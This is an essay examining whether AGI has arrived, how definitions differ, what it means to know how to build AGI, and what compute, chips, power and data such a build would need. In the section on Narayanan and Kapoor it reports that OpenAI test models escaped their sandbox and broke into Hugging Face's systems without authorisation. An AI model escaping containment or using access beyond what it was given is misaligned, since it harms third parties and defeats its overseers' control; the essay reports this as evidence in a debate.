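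Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tested Fable 5.2 against a definition of AGI he had stated in advance: as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He excluded physical work and dealing with other people. He concluded in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model was "almost" AGI.

Mollick's examples show what "almost" means. He asked Fable to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments, and designed a newsletter to tell equipment salespeople about upcoming projects. He would have been impressed if his MBA students had produced the plan. But he stopped before the launch, so we don't know whether Fable could have run the business.

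Mollick also asked Fable for original research. Fable found that when Colorado cut its fee for registering a company from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17 percent. Mollick thought the study was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. However, the paper ran to 182 pages, Fable hadn't formally registered its plan in advance as he had asked, and no human had fully checked the results.

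A larger claim followed on 22 November, when Elon Musk wrote on X, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'*). Two days earlier, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge had announced a proof he had produced with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Musk didn't say which model he meant and gave no evidence in the post, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) observes.

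Giella (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, that nobody had checked the proof. Four days later, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) described it as machine-verified, meaning a computer had checked its steps. According to the VentureBeat article, human researchers still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies. Alpöge himself wrote that he had guided Claude through the proof.

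If the proof is right, Claude helped do something the best mathematicians had failed to do for over 150 years. This is strong evidence of superhuman ability in one field, at least with an expert's guidance, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires such ability in practically every field.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, objected to Musk's claim for a different reason. He wrote that AI still can't drive a car in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice. One reader replied that a 17-year-old has also had 17 years of training, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

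The reader is right that teenagers already know a lot about roads, objects and other people before their first driving lesson. But LeCun noted that AI developers have billions of hours of driving data. His example counts against superintelligence only under a definition that includes driving. Google DeepMind's definition does not, because it covers non-physical tasks.

In early December, Altman predicted that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI can yet check whether those models meet any definition of AGI.

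### Has the threshold moved?

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of raising the threshold whenever a system reaches it. The accusation has some historical support. Musser writes that the field redrew the line between machine and human intelligence to keep the two apart after programs won at chess and Go, and again after chatbots appeared.

It is sometimes fair to move the line for AGI. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play good chess without the broad intelligence people once thought it would need. Ideas about human intelligence change too. The psychologist Anna Ivanova says in IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* that knowing a lot of facts was a hallmark of intelligence before encyclopedias and the internet, but that people now increasingly value the ability to reason about new problems.

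We can check whether someone has moved a threshold by comparing their standard before and after a system's results. By this test, ARC Prize hasn't moved its threshold. It replaces its puzzles when AI systems master them, but it still defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill as efficiently as a human. When it released ARC-AGI-3, it also said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

After Huang's post, Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* replied that Marcus had moved the threshold himself. He had helped to develop the definition based on a well-educated adult, but now relied on his ten tasks, some of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

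Forrester is right that the tasks are stricter, since very few well-educated adults can write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. But Marcus didn't invent the stricter standard in response to Astra. He and Brundage made their bet at the end of 2024, before the definition appeared in October 2025 and long before Astra. Marcus had two inconsistent standards on record, and he used the harder one.

Thresholds for AGI have also dropped. OpenAI defines AGI in its Charter, but Brockman left it to Astra's users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Huang used a billion-dollar company as his test in March but stated no test in September.

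Moved thresholds can't be the whole explanation, because different definitions give different answers even when nobody changes them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On the same evidence from 2024 and 2025, only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on Google DeepMind's levels, psychological tests or learning efficiency didn't, and the economic definition needed evidence that AI was replacing workers. One author chose and scored the definitions, so other people might reach different results.

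### Do values explain the disagreement?

In the 1950s, the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy. Calling a country a democracy is partly praise, so people who agree on how it is governed can still disagree about whether it is one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that intelligence has several of the features Gallie listed, but leaves open whether it has all of them. If intelligence is even roughly such a concept, more test results won't be enough to settle whether AGI has been reached.

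Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, find value judgements in definitions of AGI. A definition based on economic value treats unpaid work as less important, and one that leaves out physical tasks ranks mental work above manual work. They don't consider such choices mistakes, but they object to presenting them as purely technical.

They are right that someone has to choose, but the choice doesn't always reflect a ranking. A researcher who thinks nursing matters more than accounting might still leave out physical tasks because robots are expensive to test, or because she wants to forecast the effect on office jobs.

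The debate about Astra partly fits this explanation. Brockman and ARC Prize agree on its scores but disagree about what to call it. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human and would have read far less. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, thinks AGI arrived when models learned language, because people could then ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Another benchmark result wouldn't settle this disagreement.

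However, some of the dispute is factual. Chollet preferred learning efficiency to skill partly because he thought skill alone was a poor guide to how a system would handle unfamiliar tasks, and researchers can test whether he was right. People who never agree on a definition could also still agree that a particular system is AGI. If a system learned faster than any person, remembered everything that mattered and did every job better, it would meet all the definitions. Values affect the answer only while a system meets some definitions and not others.

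### A vague border

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares approaching AGI to driving from Paris to the Alps. The driver doesn't need to know exactly where the Alps begin when setting out, but in the foothills, two passengers can look at the same hill and disagree about whether they have arrived. By this account, the definition of AGI was always vague, and the vagueness only started to matter because AI systems got close.

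The timing of claims that AGI has arrived mostly fits the explanation that the term is vague. Few people made such claims before large language models, and they have become much more frequent since late 2025. Vagueness also explains disputes about degree, such as whether a system should match the median professional or the 90th percentile. If a system keeps improving, it will eventually pass both thresholds, and those disputes will end.

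But the comparison is misleading, because passengers in one car reach the mountains together, while AI's abilities advance unevenly. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero in long-term memory storage, and more progress in mathematics won't help it to remember. The argument about whether such a system has reached AGI could therefore last for years, though it would end sooner if developers fixed the missing abilities.

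### "AGI is not a milestone"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the question matters less than both sides assume. They argue that AGI isn't a milestone, so a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives nobody a reason to act.

They argue that the atomic bomb was a milestone because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and its effects were immediate. In their view, AGI has neither property. No particular level of capability marks a sudden change in AI systems, so there is no equivalent of an explosion to observe. The verdicts on Astra support this premise.

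Their next premise is that AI affects the economy only when people adopt it. Companies first have to develop products, train staff and reorganise work, and governments have to change laws. This took decades with electricity and computers. They also argue that capability is different from power, because how much a system can affect the world depends on the access people give it. They therefore reject the idea of a critical point after which people can no longer stay in control. They conclude that we could recognise AGI only after seeing its effects.

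Movements in financial markets were roughly consistent with this argument. Halperin expects real interest rates (rates after inflation) to rise by about one percentage point for each point of extra economic growth. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, and he attributes part of that to spending on data centres, but Astra added little to the rise. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US government bond yields have on average fallen slightly around major model releases. This is evidence of what investors expect, and they could be wrong.

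The best reply is that, although "AGI" is too vague to be a milestone, some narrower thresholds do matter. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity if it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Before customers had adopted Astra, OpenAI determined that it could reach this level, so the company slowed the release to add safety testing.

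Adoption may also be faster than it was for electricity. Brockman says that Astra can operate software through the screen, keyboard and mouse, so companies no longer need to connect it to each program separately. That removes one obstacle, but companies still have to train staff, satisfy regulators and decide how far to trust the system.

The premise about power is the most doubtful. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had given the models access to those systems. They got it through their own skill at breaking into computers. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better security would have kept the models inside, but the break-in still shows that a system's power depends partly on its capability, and that a system can do damage before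 anyone has adopted it.

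## Knowing how to build AGI and being able to reach it

A company can claim to know how to build an AGI even if none exists. In his personal blog post *Reflections*, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He described no method and, as VentureBeat (2025) noted, gave no date. He also wrote that there was "still so much we don't know", and that OpenAI's founders had no idea how much capital they would need.

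That month, rumours spread online that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, traces them to teasers from OpenAI employees and a post by the writer Gwern Branwen. Altman denied the rumours two weeks after publishing *Reflections*, and OpenAI's researcher Noam Brown wrote that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain". Altman's denial is consistent with his claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, since it could know how without having built it yet. Brown's remark is harder to reconcile with that claim, because if AGI depends on solving those problems, OpenAI didn't yet have the whole method. But Brown may have meant problems on the way to superintelligence, which he also said OpenAI had not achieved.

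Marcus replied to Altman the next day with a list of weaknesses he had been pointing out for years, in some cases decades. Language models became unreliable when a problem differed slightly from what they had seen in training. On problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, for instance, small changes such as new variable names cut the score of OpenAI's o1 model by 30 per cent. Models also made things up and had patchy common sense. Marcus saw no "principled" solution to any of these problems, though he didn't claim to be certain that AGI was far off.

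The Putnam result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which solve research-level mathematics problems. A method can also work without being principled, since people baked bread for thousands of years before anyone could explain yeast. So the lack of a principled solution was a reason to doubt Altman's claim but didn't refute it. What would refute the claim depends on what "know how" means.

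### Know-how without ability, and ability without know-how

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. A person can recite all the rules of chess and still be unable to play. According to *Knowing How* (Stanley and Williamson, 2001), Ryle thought that know-how is an ability, and that an ability is a complex of dispositions. If he was right, a company that can't build AGI doesn't know how to build it.

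Ryle's main argument was that treating know-how as knowledge of facts leads to an infinite regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives a version with three assumptions: whenever we do something, we use our knowledge of how to do it; that knowledge is knowledge of some fact; and using knowledge of a fact requires contemplating the fact first. To boil an egg, a cook must then contemplate a fact about boiling eggs. But contemplating is also something she does, so she must first contemplate a fact about how to contemplate, and so on without end, which means she could never boil the egg.

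Williamson and Stanley reject the argument. They point out that people do some things, such as digesting food, without using any know-how, so the first assumption holds only for intentional actions. But people often use what they know without intentionally contemplating it. Someone leaving a room can use her knowledge that turning the knob opens the door without thinking about it. I find this answer convincing, though it only removes an objection to the view that know-how is knowledge of facts.

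Their best-known example is a ski instructor who knows how to perform a complex stunt but can't perform it herself. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stanley later argued that knowing how to do something means knowing that one could do it in a particular way. On this view, an AI company could know how to build AGI without having enough chips to do it. Some philosophers object that the instructor knows how to do the stunt only in the weaker sense that she can recognise and teach the right way.

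The instructor's students have also shown that her method works by landing the stunt, and no AI company has that kind of evidence for AGI. Until someone succeeds at something, the evidence for know-how has to come from theory or smaller trials. In 1945, theory and smaller trials made physicists so sure of the uranium bomb's design that the United States used it without a full test, but they tested the more complicated plutonium bomb first. AI developers have weaker theories. They can estimate how much better a larger model will be at predicting text, but they find it much harder to predict which new tasks it will be able to do.

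It is also possible to be able to do something without knowing how. In *The Folk on Knowing How*, John Bengson, Marc Moffett and Jennifer Wright (2009) imagine a novice figure skater who is wrong about how to do a jump called a salchow. A neurological abnormality makes her body move differently from how she thinks it does, so whenever she tries the jump her way, she lands it correctly. Most of the people they surveyed thought she was able to do a salchow but didn't know how.

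Ability can be general or specific. A pianist on an aeroplane has the general ability to play the piano because she has the skill, but she lacks the specific ability to play now because there is no piano. Similarly, a company whose data centre has burned down may still have the general ability to train a large model.

The philosopher David Lewis explained such cases in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976). He argued that to say something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and that the context determines which facts. His example was his own ability to speak Finnish. Unlike an ape, he had the larynx and nervous system for it, but he had never learned the language. "Lewis can speak Finnish" is therefore true relative to the facts about his larynx and nervous system, but false relative to a set of facts that includes his never having learned it.

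### Five readings of "we can build AGI"

"We can build AGI" is ambiguous in the same way. It has at least five readings, depending on which facts we hold fixed. The claim "We can build a tunnel under this strait" has the same five readings.

| Reading | For a tunnel | For AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Possible in principle | No law of nature rules the tunnel out | Some possible machine would be an AGI |
| Method with unlimited means | Engineers have a design, but it needs more steel than the world produces | Someone has a method that would work with unlimited computing, data and time |
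| Method with obtainable means | Engineers have a design that costs $20 billion, which a government could raise | Someone has a method that would work with resources people could realistically get |
| Means in hand | The money, machines and permits are ready | A developer has the method and everything it needs |
| It will be done | The tunnel will open | Someone will build AGI |

The first four readings get stronger in order, since each requires everything the one before it does. The prediction that someone will build AGI doesn't follow from them, because a developer with the method and the means might decide not to go ahead, or a government might stop it. The prediction could also come true even if nobody has a method today, because somebody might find one later or succeed by accident.

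Most AI researchers take the first reading for granted. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, gave the usual reason in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. People learn quickly and reliably, and Sutskever called this proof that it can be done. His argument shows that a physical system can have general intelligence, but showing that a computer can have it too requires another premise, such as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system.

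Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject the argument from that principle and maintain that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that humans are complex systems and that we cannot produce a model that captures their behaviour. They also argue that cognition takes place in open-ended, "non-ergodic" environments, where even a very long record of the past may be a poor guide to the future.

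If Landgrebe and Smith are right about models, nobody will ever simulate a particular person accurately, but an AGI only has to do the tasks well. People run hospitals and raise children without an accurate model of either. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that no machine could cope as well as people do with equally imperfect models. Their argument also depends partly on which models people can produce, so even if it succeeds, it may show only that we can't find a way to build such a machine, not that one is impossible.

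### AIXI, a specification that no computer can run

AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score for universal intelligence, is the clearest example of a complete specification that is useless as a plan. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. It chooses each action in four steps:

1. It considers every program that might be generating its observations and rewards.
2. It discards every program that conflicts with what it has observed so far.
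3. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−length in bits), so that shorter programs count for more.
4. It works out which plan of action has the highest weighted total reward, and takes that plan's first action.

Suppose only two programs remain, one of 3 bits and one of 5 bits, with weights of 1/8 and 1/32. Going left earns 0.4 if the short program is right, going right earns 1 if the long one is right, and either move earns nothing otherwise. Left scores 0.4/8 = 0.05 and right scores 1/32 ≈ 0.031, so AIXI goes left. If the next observation contradicts the short program, AIXI drops it and goes right.

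AIXI has to do this for infinitely many programs. Some of them run forever without producing another observation, and no general procedure can identify all of those. So no computer, however large, can run AIXI exactly, and AIXI doesn't satisfy even the first reading.

Hutter also defined AIXI*tl*, a version that only considers programs up to a certain length and running time. A computer could run it, but each additional bit of length doubles the number of steps needed per action. At a limit of 300 bits, which is very short for a program, each action would take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. AIXI*tl* might therefore be a way to build AGI with unlimited means, but not with means anyone could obtain.

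AIXI is only a candidate, because its optimality depends on the programming language that determines how long each program is. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen language can make AIXI give so much weight to one imaginary punishment that it never tries anything new. AIXI also needs rewards from its environment, so someone would have to build a reward signal for a goal such as running a hospital well. Researchers have built practical programs based on AIXI. One from 2011 learned to play noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man, which is a long way from AGI.

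### Copying a brain

Whole-brain emulation has the opposite problem. It would require a huge but finite amount of computing, and nobody has a complete specification. Emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail, converting the scan into a model, and running the model on a computer. If the copy behaves like the original, it has the abilities of the person who was scanned. It could then match a well-educated adult, though not the median translator, accountant and programmer all at once.

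Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the plan in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). The computing power needed depends on how much detail an emulation must include, which nobody knows. They estimated that an emulation running at normal speed needs about 10¹⁸ operations a second if it is enough to model when each neuron fires, about 10²² if the electrical activity within each cell matters, and about 10⁴³ if every molecule matters. The largest supercomputers can now reach the first figure, but the last is far more than anyone can expect to have.

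The scan is a bigger obstacle. In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google published a detailed map of one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue, which took up 1,400 terabytes. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times larger, so a map of it at the same resolution would take up about 1.7 billion terabytes. A working model also needs more than a map of the connections. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, but for decades nobody could turn it into a simulation that reproduced everything the worm does, partly because the wiring doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another.

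Brain emulation is therefore probably possible in principle, since it only requires that a computer can reproduce whatever matters about a brain. But we don't yet have a method for it, even with unlimited computing power, because we don't know what to record from a brain or how to record it. We may already have enough computing power for emulation, at least on the lowest estimate, whereas AIXI*tl* is a known method that we lack the computing power to run.

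### Is learning from human data intractable?

The companies that hope to build AGI train models on data, much of it produced by people, rather than pursuing either of these plans. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that training on data can't produce a human-like system in practice. They accept that such a system is possible in principle, but they cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor's point that this alone has no practical use.

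Their argument is about an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, and it has six premises.

1. **Human thinking is a form of computation.** This is a concession to Ingenia, because it guarantees that the program she is looking for exists.
2. **She works under ideal conditions.** She can draw as many examples as she likes of a situation and how a person might behave in it, with no errors. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
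3. **She only has to pass a very low bar.** Her program may not exceed a fixed size, and it must choose a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would. If there are four possible behaviours and one is human-like, chance is 25 per cent, and 26 per cent might be enough. She doesn't even have to succeed every time, as long as her probability of success isn't negligible.
4. **A certain problem about patterns is intractable.** In this problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, someone supplies examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, and a promise. Either some efficient program under a given size gets every answer right, or no program under that size does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is NP-hard, so nearly all computer scientists would expect that no fast method exists.
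5. **A fast method for Ingenia's problem would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance.** We could give her method the yes-or-no examples as if they were human behaviour, test the resulting program on new examples, and repeat this several times. If the best program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, there is none. Since no fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance exists, Ingenia can't have one either.
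6. **Real engineers have a harder problem than Ingenia.** Their data is messy and incomplete, so if she can't succeed, neither can they.

"Fast" here refers to how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. If describing a situation takes *n* bits, a fast method might need *n*² steps and a slow one 2ⁿ. At 10 bits, that is 100 steps against about 1,000. At 100 bits, it is 10,000 against about 10³⁰, and a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years to finish the slow method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AGI within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely, and that the systems companies produce in the meantime are "decoys", which look human-like until someone tests them rigorously.

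*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) locates the error in the fifth premise. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but to solve Perfect-vs-Chance it would have to work on any examples that a computer can generate efficiently, including ones that resemble nothing people do. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, so a method can ignore many patterns it would otherwise have to consider. A method could use this structure to learn human behaviour and still fail to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

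He supports this with a reductio. Every step of the proof still holds if we replace "human behaviour" with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. The proof would then show that no machine can learn to label those photographs in practice, but a neural network did so in 2012. The same kind of substitution would even show that no machine can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

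The neural network succeeded partly because its design suited natural images, an advantage known as an inductive bias. Guerzhoy argues that a sound proof would have to rule out a design that suits human behaviour equally well. It would also need a mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has.

One could repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behaviour contains the hard patterns after all. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people have little working memory and need pen and paper for long calculations. Learning becomes easier if the training data includes what they write down, but without it the problem may be hard for an uninteresting reason. For example, no machine could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but an AGI wouldn't need to predict them.

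Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as published. He doesn't claim that learning human behaviour is tractable, and perhaps it isn't. But even a repaired proof would apply only to systems that have to behave like people. The OpenAI Charter defines AGI as systems that do most work better than people, and the best chess programs play better than people without choosing the moves a human would choose.

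### Building AGI without understanding it

Most developers of large models can't explain in detail how the models do what they do. Sutskever told Patel that pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, is very hard to reason about. When a model makes a mistake, it is hard to tell whether the training data happened to include too little on that point. Success sometimes surprises developers too. Altman wrote that OpenAI always expected a tipping point for AI but was surprised that it turned out to be ChatGPT.

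So a company might train an AGI that it can't explain, which raises the question of whether it knew how to build one. Its engineers would understand what they had done better than the skater, who is wrong about what her own body is doing. Like a baker who knows a recipe but no chemistry, they would know exactly which data, program and settings they had used, and could repeat the process.

But a recipe counts as a recipe for AGI only once someone has reason to believe it will produce AGI. Suppose a company trains ten models in ten different ways, hoping that one will be an AGI, and the seventh is. Each method was a guess until the results came in, so nobody could truthfully have said "we know how to build AGI" before the AGI existed.

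A baker who only knows the recipe can't predict what will happen if she changes the flour. Similarly, developers who can't explain how their AGI works would find it hard to predict whether the next version will keep an ability, or how the system will behave in a situation they haven't tested.

Building an AGI might not explain human intelligence. Van Rooij and colleagues use "makeism" for the idea that we can explain thinking by building something that thinks. They object that different procedures can produce the same behaviour. For example, two computers can sort the same list into the same order, one by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items and the other by inserting each item in its place, and you can't tell from the sorted list which computer used which method. This objection holds even if their proof fails. It also applies to brain emulation, because an engineer could copy every neuron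 correctly without learning why that arrangement of neurons can do algebra.

### What Altman claimed and what Sutskever denied

Altman's sentence best fits the reading "method with obtainable means". He must have meant more than that AGI is possible in principle or with unlimited computing, because neither claim would have been news in 2025. But he didn't say that OpenAI had everything it needed. In the post, he doesn't predict when AGI will arrive, and says only that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025.

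The post supports this reading of what Altman meant, but it contains little evidence that he was right. It expresses his confidence, which the company he leads needs investors to share. The best evidence available at the time was OpenAI's new reasoning models, which Brown called "a new scaling paradigm" that was still at an early stage. It was also unclear what Altman meant by AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". TIME took the phrase to mean the Charter's definition, while VentureBeat used OpenAI's looser one, "generally smarter than humans".

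OpenAI's later progress also doesn't show whether the company already knew how to build AGI in January 2025. Even if everyone agreed that GPT-6 Astra, released 20 months after the post, was an AGI, OpenAI might have followed a method it already had when the post was published, or it might have solved the missing problems in between.

Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". Models would keep improving, but they wouldn't become the system he had in mind, which he said "we don't know how to build". According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that he expected scaling to keep producing progress, but that "something important" would still be missing.

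Sutskever thinks the missing part is reliable generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does almost as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first.

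He still expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years. So he predicts that someone will build AGI but denies that anyone has the method. These views are consistent, but a forecast about an undiscovered method is hard to justify. He said he had ideas about the missing principle but couldn't discuss them freely, which makes his view as hard to check as Altman's. He also has a commercial interest, since his company, Safe Superintelligence, is pursuing a different approach from OpenAI's.

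Discovering how to build AGI may take far less computing than building it. Sutskever pointed out that no single experiment in developing the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models use, needed more than 64 graphics chips. A small company might therefore discover how to build AGI but lack the computers to build it. He also acknowledged that human neurons might do more computing than people think, in which case even a good method would need more resources.

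Altman and Sutskever can both be right if they mean different things by AGI. Altman's traditional definition is about the work a system can do, and a system might do most jobs well because its developers trained it on each of them. Sutskever wants a system more like a bright 15-year-old, who knows little but can learn any job. A system trained on every job in advance could still lack that ability to learn, and so fall short of his standard.

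Altman and Sutskever do disagree if most work requires learning on the job. Patel remarked that a new employee at Safe Superintelligence probably takes six months to become productive, and much of what people learn in that time isn't written down. If no amount of advance training can replace learning on the job, a company without Sutskever's missing principle doesn't know how to build AGI in Altman's sense either. Astra's quick learning in the ARC-AGI-3 games is some evidence against Sutskever, but those games, unlike most new jobs, have fixed rules and definite goals.

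## What a known method still needs before AGI is reached

A company that knew how to build AGI would still need chips, electricity, data and money, and would then have to decide to go ahead. Researchers can measure most of these, so the evidence about them is better than the evidence about whether anyone has a method.

### The computing gap

Developers count the compute for a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The largest run of known size, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Nobody knows how much compute AGI would need. If it needed 10²⁹ FLOP, for example, the run would have to be about 200 times larger than Grok 4's, and the time needed to reach that size would depend on how fast the largest runs grow.

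| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs keep to their trend since 2020 | 5× | 3.3 |
| Training runs grow only as fast as the supply of new chips | 2.5× | 5.8 |
| Growth slows further | 2× | 7.6 |
| Training runs keep to their trend, and better algorithms cut the requirement by two-thirds every year | 15× in effect | 2.0 |

The fivefold trend may already have weakened. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and on that trend the largest run of September 2026 should have been about seven times as large. Developers publish less now, so there may well be larger, undisclosed runs. But OpenAI broke its own pattern in 2025. Each GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Its predecessor, the very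 large GPT-4.5, had disappointed people. An Epoch AI analyst told Transformer he believed that OpenAI considered it worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model. So even 10²⁹ FLOP might not be enough if a developer used it poorly.

### Chips, power and money

A developer can make a training run bigger by using more chips, better chips or more time. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in size since 2018, but Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027 and thinks longer ones wouldn't make economic sense. After that, nearly all the growth would have to come from more or better chips.

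The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. Colossus 2 would therefore take about five years to do 10²⁹ FLOP. Finishing in nine months would require the equivalent of 10.5 million H100s, or seven such data centres.

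Epoch AI found that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, one site could be seven times the size of Colossus 2 in about 20 months. Known plans are more modest. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. A developer could also split the run between several sites. The largest sites now draw close to a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, so seven of them would need nearly seven gigawatts with today's chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in total in 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" number in 2027. OpenAI might then have enough capacity for the run, but it would have to take much of that capacity from customers and other research. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so a company that started building in December 2026 would finish around the start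 of 2029.

The supply of chips limits AI developers as a group. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year. If the largest run took up 3 per cent of the world's new capacity this year and both trends continued, it would take up 96 per cent in five years. In 2025, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited the production of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so even a buyer with unlimited funds would have had to wait for factories to expand.

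Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to show that the most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as in 2023. If a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP costs roughly $500 million, a run 200 times larger would cost $100 billion at the same prices. But a dollar spent on chips buys about 49 per cent more performance each year, so the larger run would cost about $27 billion after 3.3 years and under $5 billion after 7.6.

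OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so the richest developers could afford a $27 billion training run. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that most spending on research compute goes to experiments and unreleased models rather than final training runs, so a developer would need a research compute budget much larger than $27 billion.

### Data and unsolved problems

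Developers count training text in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. By a common rule of thumb, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter (the numbers that training adjusts), and training takes about six operations per parameter per token. At those ratios, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP should train a model with 29 trillion parameters on 580 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of high-quality text at roughly 300 trillion tokens and expects developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

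Developers could make up for a shortage of text by training on the same text more than once, adding images and video, or relying more on training by trial and error, which needs little new text. But trial and error works best where a computer can check the answers, and no program can check most of what a new employee learns on the job.

Research problems are the hardest condition to put a date on. A method for AGI may need a way to store new memories, on which GPT-5 scored zero, or the reliable generalisation that Sutskever considers missing. More money and chips would allow more experiments, but they can't guarantee that one of them works. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists running a business among the things AI still struggles to do. AI might speed up its own development. Epoch AI reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently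 been doubling about every month, but this measures usage, not how much faster the researchers solve problems.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known attempt to estimate the requirement is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra separately estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms and in what year a developer could afford that much. She defined a transformative model as one whose copies would together have at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution.

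There was no transformative model to measure, so she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computing had gone into producing it. That has several possible answers, the "anchors". Epoch AI lists these typical values and the weight she gave each:

| Anchor | What it assumes | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computing as a brain does up to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
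| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes between 17 minutes and 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes between 12 days and 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computing as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

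The remaining 10 per cent covered the possibility that all the anchors were far too low.

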